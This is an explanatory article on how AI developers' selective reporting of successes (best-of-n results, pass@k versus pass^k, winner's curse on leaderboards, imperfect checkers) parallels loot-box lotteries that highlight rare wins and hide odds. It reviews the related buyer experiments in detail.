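# Selective reporting of rare successes in AI capability claims, compared with highlighted lottery wins

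## What a best-of-n result is, and why it is compared with a lottery win

Selective reporting of rare successes in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of publishing a system's successful attempts while leaving out the failures or the number of attempts. Developers can do this because the same system may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. A company may show the best of twenty generated videos, or announce that its model has solved an open problem in mathematics without mentioning how many other problems the model tried. Some sellers market lotteries in a similar way, advertising big wins without showing the odds, and economists have found in experiments that buyers then overestimate their chance of winning. It is less clear whether readers of AI announcements make the same mistake. That depends on what developers publish and how readers interpret it, neither of which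 determines what the systems can do.

### Why one attempt fails and the next succeeds

Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question twice may therefore produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be the same every time.

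In practice the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server with many users handles their requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

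Small differences matter more when the system is an agent, a language model that repeatedly issues a command, sees the result and decides what to do next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a test in which agents repair faults in real software. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the early difference then grew into a different repair strategy. Depending on the set-up, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher on the whole test than the worst.

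Averaging over 500 tasks smooths out most of the variation between runs, which can be far larger on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice on the same task and then 0.70. Someone who saw only one run of each could have ranked either model higher.

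In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the variation in agents' scores is due to chance. Their agents had to find a published scientific model, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images, and operate it correctly. The team collected more than 18,000 runs, varying the information the agent received, the time it had and the language model it used. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating an identical set-up, and the rest from changing it. The language models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and not the strongest available, and the share may well be different for a better system or another kind of task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that their strongest model was more consistent than a weaker one, though it too solved many tasks on some runs and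 not on others.

### One success in ten attempts

So "can it do this task?" often has no yes-or-no answer. What the system has is a success rate: the share of single attempts that succeed, where an attempt is one run of the system on one task. Technical papers write it pass@1. Take a system that solves a certain task once in ten tries. Its success rate on that task is 10%, and a user who runs it once should expect to be disappointed. The rate belongs to the task as much as to the system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. (The guide's words for an attempt and a checker are "trial" and "grader".)

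If the developer runs the system ten times and keeps the attempt that worked, the result is a best-of-n result, with n equal to ten. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compared the method to several students working on an exam separately, then submitting only the best solution among them. Human contestants would probably score higher too if the rules allowed this.

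A checker has to recognise the good attempt. It may be a person, a suite of software tests, a second model that scores answers, or a proof assistant, which is a program that verifies every logical step of a mathematical argument. The result depends heavily on the checker's quality. If one proof in ten is right, a proof assistant will find it, provided the system has written the proofs in the assistant's formal language. A scoring model that favours confident prose may pick one of the nine wrong proofs, in which case the extra attempts have helped very little.

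Best-of-n therefore differs slightly from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct according to the answer key, even if no one could identify the correct attempt without the key. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts are correct. For the system with a 10% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 65%, while the chance of ten successes is one in ten billion. Real systems show a similar but smaller gap. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, includes three runs of one agent over 107 tasks. The agent solved 29 tasks in an average run, 47 in at least one of the three runs, and 14 in all three. A headline could accurately report any of these figures.

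A reader can tell them apart by the denominator, the number of attempts or problems against which the successes should be counted. In the small example it is ten. If a developer tries a system once on each of a thousand open questions and announces only the five it settled, the missing denominator is a thousand. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a case where the researchers reported the denominator. Four mathematicians, including Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. It improved on the best known solution in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in eight. The rate of 23 in 67 gives a reader some idea of how often to expect an improvement on similar problems.

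Best-of-n is not dishonest in itself. A user who has the same checker and can pay for ten attempts can do what the developer did. A correct proof is correct no matter how many attempts the system needed to find it. The number of attempts matters for other questions, such as how likely the next attempt is to succeed and how much a success costs.

### Rare wins and hidden odds

The lotteries in the comparison are mostly loot boxes, video game packages that players buy without knowing what is inside. In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) distinguish two practices companies use to sell them.

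The mobile game Clash Royale highlights rare wins. Members of a clan get a message in their group chat when one of them receives a high-value item for the first time, but not when someone receives an ordinary item. The players see a highlighted sample, which is a display of only the best outcomes from a much larger set. Every message is true, but players can't tell from the messages how many item boxes were opened without producing one.

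The other practice is to censor the odds by publishing them only for broad groups of outcomes, which hides the chance of the best one. Apex Legends publishes its odds by tier of rarity and not by item. Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner (2024), in *What drives demand for loot boxes?*, describe a more extreme case in the football game FIFA Ultimate Team, where packs contain players of varying strength and any published odds cover wide bands of strength. The worst player in a band can be worth around a thousandth of the best. A buyer can learn the chance of getting some player from the band, but not the chance of getting the best one. Cordes and colleagues add that state lotteries typically use neither practice and usually make their odds available, so an ordinary national lottery is a poor model for the comparison.

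Like a lottery that highlights its winners, an AI developer can show chosen successes, such as a video of the run that worked, a page of the best sample answers or a list of solved problems. It can also hide the odds by leaving out the failures or the number of attempts. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, holds that both practices are common in his field. He writes that much of the public evidence suffers from severe reporting bias, the tendency for successes to be published more often than failures, and that developers frequently do not disclose the number of attempts, the computing power or the human help behind a result. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, make a similar complaint, calling announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

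The comparison fits the odds less closely than the wins. Censored odds state a true probability, but for too wide a group. The closest equivalent in AI is perhaps the average score on a test that mixes easy and hard tasks, since a system can have a high average while failing almost all the hard ones. A game company also knows the odds of its loot boxes because it sets them, whereas an AI developer can learn a success rate only by running the system many times and counting. A missing success rate may therefore mean that the developer concealed it, or that nobody ever measured it.

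### Three links to test separately

The charge that AI announcements mislead people as lottery displays do contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The reporting link is the claim that developers highlight successes and leave out how many attempts they made. It can be tested by checking whether their announcements, technical reports, papers and demonstration videos give the number of attempts, who or what chose the example shown, and what happened to the other attempts. A single case proves that the practice occurs, but showing how common it is requires a count across many publications, or across everything one developer released in a given period. Selective presentation of lotteries can be studied more directly, as Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues did by having some participants act as sellers and choose how to present a lottery to buyers.

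The belief link concerns whether readers expect more successes than they will get, so testing it requires studying readers as well as announcements. Readers may judge from the cases they see as if nobody had selected them, which is called selection neglect, or they may allow for the selection quite well. The lottery experiments offer a model. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register study plans, includes a question asking buyers to imagine playing the lottery 100 times and say how often they would win the top prize. The researchers can compare the answers with the true odds and with the answers of a control group that saw the same lottery with its full odds. An equivalent test for AI would show one group the selected successes and another the complete record, ask both how many of the next 100 attempts will succeed, and then run those attempts. General surveys of trust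 in AI are not enough because they don't include a measured success rate to compare with that trust. Willingness to pay, the highest price a person would pay for something, is a useful but indirect measure, because people may pay more for a product for reasons unrelated to how often they expect it to work.

The accuracy link concerns whether the figure misstates what the system can do. The way to check is to run the system again on tasks fixed in advance and publish every outcome. Adamczewski and Bloom took this approach. They chose 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, gave each system one attempt per problem with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and used a proof checker to verify the answers. Even this careful design can understate a system's mathematical ability, because the system may find a correct argument but fail to write it in the formal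 language the checker requires.

A claim about what a system can do is also incomplete unless it states the conditions. In a July 2025 post on Mastodon, Tao argued that AI capability is not a single quantity and can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a system gets, and with how people report the results. In a later essay, he turned this into a template with blanks for details such as the expense, the level of human supervision and the success rate. For the system that succeeded once in ten attempts, an accurate report would say that it solved the task within ten attempts, with a proof assistant to pick out the right one. Just saying that it "solves this task" would be a false report to a customer who will run it once and has no checker.

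Any of the links can hold while another fails. Suppose the developer publishes only the one success. If readers assume that companies show their best work, and guess that the system succeeds about one time in ten, the selective reporting hasn't inflated their expectations. They might even guess too low. Readers can also overestimate the system after full disclosure, if the developer states that it made ten attempts and they remember only that the system solved the problem. And a mathematician who has a checked proof of a theorem doesn't need to know how many attempts failed to know that the theorem is true.

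## Theory: what the best of many attempts can tell a reader

If a system has a 10% success rate, its 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts comes from a short calculation. An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

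If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the probability that ten in a row fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A reader of an announcement usually has to work backwards, using the developer's best result from many attempts to estimate how often a single attempt works. Sometimes the published figures allow a good estimate, and sometimes they are consistent with almost any success rate.

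### Estimating pass@k from a record of attempts

Nobody knows a system's true success rate on a task, so evaluators run the system n times and count the successes, c. They could then put c/n into the formula in place of p, but for k above 1 this gives too low an answer on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator that is right on average, and many later studies use it:

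1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The estimate is therefore the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains it the same way. Suppose a system succeeds twice in ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. The simple formula with p = 0.2 gives 67.2%.

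The estimator works only if the failures are counted and n is fixed in advance. A developer who keeps trying until something works, then accurately reports "one success in n attempts", still gives a misleading impression. If the true success rate is 10%, the reported rate averages about 26%, because a success on the first attempt enters the average as 100%.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short Python problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts, where one working program counted as a solution. Codex is now obsolete, but these results made repeated attempts a standard part of AI evaluation.

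### How far the best of many attempts can inflate a success rate

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is at most k times the success rate p, and at most 1/p times. The first limit holds because adding up the k separate chances gives k × p, and this sum counts a series with two successes twice, so the real chance can't be larger. The second holds because pass@k can't be more than 1.

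The table uses three of the Python problems as examples because Chen and colleagues give Codex's success rate on each: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The other figures in it are calculated from the formula.

| Success rate | pass@10 | Inflation | pass@100 | Inflation | Limit (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 1.1 times | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 17% | 84% | 5 times | 100% | 5.9 times | 5.9 times |
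| 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.8 times | 39% | 79 times | 200 times |

Reporting the best of a hundred attempts instead of a single attempt makes little difference on the easy problem, but on the hard one, a reader who mistook the best of a hundred for a typical attempt would overestimate the chance of success by a factor of 79. The comparison with lottery wins is therefore strongest for tasks that a system rarely solves, which are often the ones where a success is news.

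### One average, many possible mixes of tasks

Published scores are nearly always averages over many tasks, and the formula does not work on averages. A system with an average success rate of 10% has a pass@10 of 65% if its success rate is 10% on every task. If it instead always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing and its pass@10 is 10%.

These are the two extremes, so a reader who knows just that pass@10 is 65% can conclude only that the average success rate is between 10% and 65%. The range gets wider with more attempts. Codex scored 70.2% with 100 attempts, and from that alone a reader could conclude only that its single-attempt score was between 1.2% and 70.2%.

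Repeated attempts by real systems tend to solve far fewer problems than they would if every problem were equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed attempts by the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 128 problems from MATH, a test of competition-style mathematics. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them, but they solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. The gap was larger in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave the even smaller Gemma-2B 10,000 attempts at each of 140 competitive programming problems. This raised its score more than 300-fold, from 0.02% to 7.1%, but the score would have been about 86% if the model had had the same 0.02% chance on every problem.

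As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the system has any chance of solving. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) recommends replacing pass@k with a curve showing what share of tasks a system solves at each level of reliability. The choice of k can also reverse a ranking. A system that always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest beats the system with a 10% chance on every task when each gets one attempt. With ten attempts each, it still scores 15%, while the other system scores 65%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies a training method in which models learn from automatically checked answers. It warns that single-attempt and many-attempt scores can move in opposite directions, so it reports scores for 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts.

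### Succeeding every time

Pass@k requires at least one of k attempts to succeed, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k, and the estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Two successes in ten attempts give a pass@2 of 38% and a pass^2 of 2%. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure for work such as customer service, where a company needs an agent to handle the same request correctly every time. In its test with simulated shop customers, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts.

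Even that 25% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If the system had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. Uneven success rates across tasks lower pass@k but raise pass^k, because the tasks that a system always solves still count as passes however many times they are repeated.

The gap persists in much newer models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as issuing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 was only nine points behind on single attempts, at 57.4%, but completed 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, another Chinese model, succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts, completing 89.4% of the tasks at least once and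 10.9% every time. Its developer could truthfully advertise a figure about eight times the one a cautious customer would want.

Such gaps also appear with fewer than 20 attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. Bjarnason and colleagues found that their strongest model was more consistent, and these measures show the same pattern. A weaker agent had a success rate of 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The stronger one had a success rate of 63.5% and a smaller gap, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

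### Reporting the highest of several noisy scores

Developers can also select among scores for a whole test. They may try ten variants of a model, or the same model with ten prompts, and publish the highest score. Luck affects every score and probably raised the highest one, so that score tends to overstate the model's ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The overstatement from reporting only the best of several scores is easy to calculate in a simple case. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For a system that truly solves half of all tasks of the kind tested, it is about 2.2 percentage points on a test of 500 tasks. If a developer tests ten equally good variants of this system and their errors are independent, the best score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the developer can expect to report about 53.4% instead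 of 50%. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard errors with two to 2.5 with a hundred.

Reporting the highest score among several variants differs from best-of-n sampling, which can produce something useful, such as a correct proof from ten attempts. When ten variants are equally good, the one with the highest score is no better than the other nine.

The ten variants usually face the same tasks, so their errors overlap and the overstatement is smaller. But variation between runs is enough to cause overstatement, even without different variants. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, ten identical runs averaged 23.9% and the best scored 26.4%, 1.8 standard deviations above the average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which two identical copies of a model received different scores on a public leaderboard. This matters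 because developers can test variants there privately.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 AI leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random subsets of a test's tasks, ranked the models again on each subset, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded the same model's score on the full test. After rescaling for the size of the subsets, they estimated that leaders' scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, depending on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs that Bjarnason and colleagues also used, the correction lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than the correction. The method treats a test's tasks as a random sample of possible tasks, which is only roughly true of real tests.

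Choosing among prompts has a similar effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The best-scoring prompts' reported scores were 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, although part of this gap arises because the two figures treat the choice of prompt differently. In only 21 of the 44 comparisons in one group, the inflated scores correctly showed whether tuning had helped at all.

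The same thing happens with single tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks for which a benchmark had already recorded a pass or a fail. Where the repeats varied, recorded passes tended to score lower when repeated and recorded failures higher. These changes cancelled out in the average over all tasks, so the overall score looked stable. But someone who had read only about the passes would have expected better results than the repeats gave. Agents passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

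### When the checker is reliable

A user with a proof assistant to check each attempt can reproduce a developer's best-of-n result by paying for n attempts. At a success rate of 10%, the first correct proof takes ten attempts on average. In this setting, pass@k fairly describes what a user can get by paying for k attempts, and *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) uses it in this sense for automated theorem proving. When later attempts build on feedback from earlier ones, the attempts are not independent and the pass@k formula no longer holds, so the study counts how often the system has succeeded by the k-th attempt.

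Many attempts with a cheap model can cost less than one attempt with an expensive model and solve more tasks. Brown and colleagues compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, an easier version of the software test. Five attempts per task with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models are now old, and the comparison assumes that the user has tests that can identify a correct repair.

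The same DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts per task, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. This result did much to popularise repeated attempts. One weakness is that the same software tests were used both to pick out successful repairs and to decide whether they were correct, so a faulty repair that passed the tests counted as a success. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the tasks, the tests could pass a repair on one run and fail it on another, though leaving those tasks out changed the results little.

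### When wrong answers get past the checker

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer, but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. An attempt is right with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability f × (1 − p). Among accepted answers, the share that is right is therefore

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

More attempts make it likelier that the checker accepts an answer, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right. The user's chance of getting a right answer can't exceed that share, however many attempts are made. With a success rate of 10% and a checker that passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the limit is 69%. Ten attempts then give the user a right answer 55% of the time, compared with 65% for a perfect checker. With a success rate of 1%, the limit drops to 17%, and most accepted answers are wrong. Iyengar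 derives a more general version of this result that also covers checkers that reject some right answers.

When correct answers are rarer, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematical problems. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had passed, and found more errors on problems that had needed more attempts before any answer passed.

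Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much repeated attempts can improve results in coding. They let models make many attempts at the Python problems from the Codex study, accepted programs that passed the original tests, and then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted programs were faulty. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated when a user should stop trying. Assuming a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so programs accepted later came mostly from hard problems, where faulty programs were more common.

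A stronger model raises this ceiling, although its errors are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model writes fewer incorrect programs, so most of its accepted programs can still be correct. If 90% of its programs are correct and the tests accept 31% of the incorrect ones, about 97% of the accepted programs are correct.

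For many tasks the only affordable checker is another language model, and repeating its checks brings limited gains. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 scorings rather than using one raised the checker's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random error but leaves any mistake the checker makes consistently. Different models also share mistakes. In the data Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine brought no gain on those problems, but it brought gains of up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions.

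### When only the answer key can pick the winner

In many evaluations, you need the answer key to tell which attempt is correct, and a user who had the key wouldn't need the system. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2021, describing pass@k as the best of k samples "picked by an oracle". In their tests, a refined version of Codex produced at least one working program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead kept only the program that the model had given the highest average probability per token, it worked for 44.5% of the problems.

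*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between pass@k and what a real checker achieves. This gap can be very wide. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts Llama-3-8B-Instruct made at each MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Their best method for choosing an answer without the answer key improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Reporting 98.4% as the accuracy a user would get would more than double the real figure.

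Some correct answers may come from luck rather than skill. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) points out that pass@k counts a lucky guess the same as sound reasoning. Guessing is much less of a worry when the answer could be any number, and Brown and colleagues found little sign of it on such problems. They read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer to a school-level mathematics problem. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems that the model rarely solved. The model could evidently produce good solutions to those problems, but a user without the answer key had no dependable way to find them.

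## Experiments in which buyers see rare wins and hidden odds

A reader who knows how many attempts a success took can often estimate the success rate reasonably well. Lotteries are convenient for testing whether people do this, because the researcher sets the odds. In two experiments with lotteries modelled on loot boxes, hiding the odds greatly inflated buyers' estimates of their chance of winning the top prize. Highlighting rare wins had a smaller and less certain effect.

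### Four ways to present the same lottery

Cordes and colleagues recruited 617 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and offered each person five lotteries. Every lottery had a 1% chance of paying a top prize of 100 to 180 coins and a 9% to 49% chance of paying 10 coins, and otherwise paid nothing. The average payout was 4.3 coins.

Participants were in four groups. The control group saw the full odds, for example 90% for nothing, 9% for 10 coins and 1% for 100 coins. The second group saw censored odds, which showed only the chance of winning some prize, 10% in this example. The third saw the full odds and a highlighted sample, the five highest outcomes in 400 actual draws of the lottery. The fourth saw the censored odds and the highlighted sample, which is closest to how games sell loot boxes. The researchers told everyone who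 saw a sample how they had selected it.

Participants estimated how often they would win the top prize in 100 draws, then stated the highest price they would pay for one draw. One in six received a bonus that depended on one of these prices. The researchers used a standard procedure in which the stated price determines whether the participant buys the draw but not how much they pay, so participants gain nothing by stating a price above or below what the draw is worth to them.

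The table shows the results of this experiment and a second one from 2025 in which other participants acted as sellers. The 2024 figures are increases over the control group, and the 2025 figures are averages. The correct belief is always 1 in 100.

| What buyers saw | Price offered, 2024 | Belief, 2024 | Price offered, 2025 | Belief, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full odds | (control) | (control) | 12.7 coins | 4.9 in 100 |
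| Full odds and highlighted sample | +43% | +3.1 points | 16.3 coins | 9.4 in 100 |
| Censored odds | +45% | +12.3 points | 20.0 coins | 18.6 in 100 |
| Censored odds and highlighted sample | +100% | +17.4 points | 23.1 coins | 21.2 in 100 |

In the 2024 experiment, the highlighted sample and the censored odds raised the prices buyers offered by almost the same amount, but the censored odds raised buyers' beliefs about winning four times as much. The control group already offered roughly 10 coins for a lottery that paid 4.3 on average, so Cordes and colleagues count as overspending only what the other groups offered beyond that.

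### How buyers filled in the missing odds

Buyers who saw censored odds tended to split the chance of winning equally between the two prizes. If a lottery had a 40% chance of paying something, they typically put the chance of the top prize at about 20%, when it was 1%. Cordes and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people who are unsure of a probability shift their estimates towards "fifty-fifty".

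An equal split is a defensible guess for someone who knows nothing else about the lottery, but most people know that large prizes are usually rarer than small ones. These buyers seem to have made little use of that knowledge. The same guess can cost shoppers money. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues describe how the toy company Pop Mart sells figures in sealed boxes and displays equal odds for all the items in a series. A buyer might conclude that the rare "hidden" figure turns up in one box in 13. The true rate is one in 144, which the company gives only in the fine print on its website.

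The highlighted sample worked differently because buyers in that group could see the 1% on the screen, so the list of wins gave them no new information about the odds. In the control group, 85% of answers matched the stated odds of 1 in 100, compared with 62% in the highlighted-sample group. Most answers were still correct, and the average rose by 3.1 points because of the minority that didn't match. Some of those answers may not have been mistakes, since the question asked how many times the buyer would win, and a person who feels lucky can answer "twice" without misunderstanding the odds.

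On average, about 72% of the outcomes in such a list are top prizes, so buyers who treated it as a fair sample would have expected to win about 72 times in 100. The buyers' actual average estimates were far lower, so any selection neglect was only partial.

Cordes and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the answers that contradicted the information on the screen. The highlighted sample then had no significant effect on price, with either full or censored odds. This check may understate the sample's effect, because it removes the people whom the sample may have misled. Still, it suggests that the sample's effect depends on a minority of decisions, whereas censored odds misled buyers whose answers were consistent with everything they had seen.

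### What a careful buyer would infer from the five best of 400 draws

The list of five wins can be surprisingly informative for someone who doesn't know the odds. With a 1% chance per draw, 400 draws produce four top prizes on average. If they produce fewer than five, the list has room for all of them, and small prizes fill the remaining places. The buyer then knows exactly how many top prizes there were. The probability of this is

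Σ C(400, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(400 − j), summed over j = 0 to 4

which comes to about 63%. A buyer who sees four top prizes and one small prize can work out that 4 draws in 400 won the top prize, which gives an estimate of 1%.

In the other 37% of cases, all five places show the top prize, and the buyer learns only that it came up at least five times in 400. That rules out very small chances but little else, because a true chance of 3% would almost always produce the same list as a true chance of 30%.

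Suppose a buyer with censored odds knows that the chance of winning something is 30%, and considers every chance of the top prize between 0% and 30% equally likely. Before seeing the list, this buyer estimates the chance of the top prize at 15%. The estimate falls to 1.2% after a list with four top prizes, but rises slightly above the original 15%, to 15.6%, after a list with five. If the true chance is 1%, the estimate after seeing a list is about 6% on average.

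Cordes and colleagues likewise expected the average belief to fall if buyers reasoned carefully, but it was 5.1 points higher among those who saw the list of wins as well as the censored odds than among those who saw only the censored odds. With contradictory answers excluded, the two groups' beliefs did not differ significantly, although seeing the list should have more than halved buyers' belief. Few buyers can therefore have done the calculation. They either took the wins as good news or ignored the list.

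The calculation also requires the total number of draws, which was 400. Four top prizes among the best five draws would suggest a chance of 20% if there were 20 draws, but 0.1% if there were 4,000. Players who see rare wins announced in a game such as Clash Royale don't know the total, and neither do readers who are shown five problems an AI system solved but not told how many it tried.

Cordes and colleagues regard their estimate for the highlighted sample as a lower bound because real sellers seldom explain how they chose the wins on display. This is plausible, but regular players in real games also open losing boxes themselves, which could correct their expectations in a way that five decisions in an 11-minute study could not.

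### Do inflated beliefs explain the higher prices?

Cordes and colleagues conclude that buyers offered more because they overestimated their chance of winning. They tested this by comparing prices after adjusting for buyers' stated beliefs. If beliefs were the whole explanation, the presentation should make no further difference. According to the article's text, the effects of presentation became insignificant, but the published results table only partly supports this. After the adjustment, buyers who saw both features still offered 6.0 coins more than the control group, down from 10.0, and the difference was clearly significant. A weaker effect of 3.3 coins remained for the highlighted sample alone. Only the effect of censored odds alone lost its significance completely.

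The discrepancy may arise because the table and the text use different measures of belief. The table adjusts for the believed chance of the top prize given that the buyer wins something, while the text probably refers to an analysis of the raw answers. Even if the results matched perfectly, they would not show that beliefs affect the price buyers state, because beliefs were not randomly assigned. Someone who finds a lottery appealing might state both a high chance of winning and a high price.

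A follow-up experiment with 414 people gives another reason for doubt. The researchers showed one group the censored odds and the highlighted sample, but also told them that the two prizes were not equally likely and gave them unbiased information about the odds. This lowered beliefs significantly compared with a group that saw only the censored odds and the sample. The price fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance, and both beliefs and prices stayed above those of a control group with full odds. Unbiased information may therefore correct what people believe without changing what they pay, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest fall in price.

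Changes in beliefs also explain the size of the price increase better for the highlighted sample than for censored odds. Each percentage point of belief that shifts from the small prize to the top prize adds about 1.3 coins to the average lottery's perceived value. The highlighted sample raised belief in the top prize by 3.1 points, worth about 4 coins, and prices rose by 4.3. Censored odds raised it by 12.3 points, worth about 16 coins, but prices rose by only 4.8. Buyers may have been reluctant to bet on odds they had guessed, as people often dislike gambling on unknown odds.

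A further weakness is that neither experiment paid participants for accurate beliefs, so they lost no money by giving a careless or hopeful answer. This choice is reasonable, since both teams cite evidence that the usual ways of paying for accuracy distort the answers. However, the prices did involve real money, and they rose too.

### When sellers choose the presentation

In the 2024 experiment the researchers decided how each lottery looked, but Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues left this to 401 participants who acted as sellers, each paired with a different buyer. A seller chose how to present five lotteries of the same kind as before and set a price for each. The buyer saw the chosen presentation and bid without knowing the price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the lottery was sold. One pair in seven played for real money, so these sellers had a reason to make their lotteries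 attractive.

Sellers who could choose only between full odds and full odds with a highlighted sample added the sample in 77% of cases. Those who could only censor the odds did so in 79% of cases. A third group could use either feature, both or neither. They used at least one in 91% of cases, compared with the 75% expected if they had chosen at random among the four options, and they used both in about half of cases. The share of sellers who presented all five lotteries with full odds and nothing else was 4% among those who could only add a sample, 9% among those who could only censor the odds and 3% among those who could do both.

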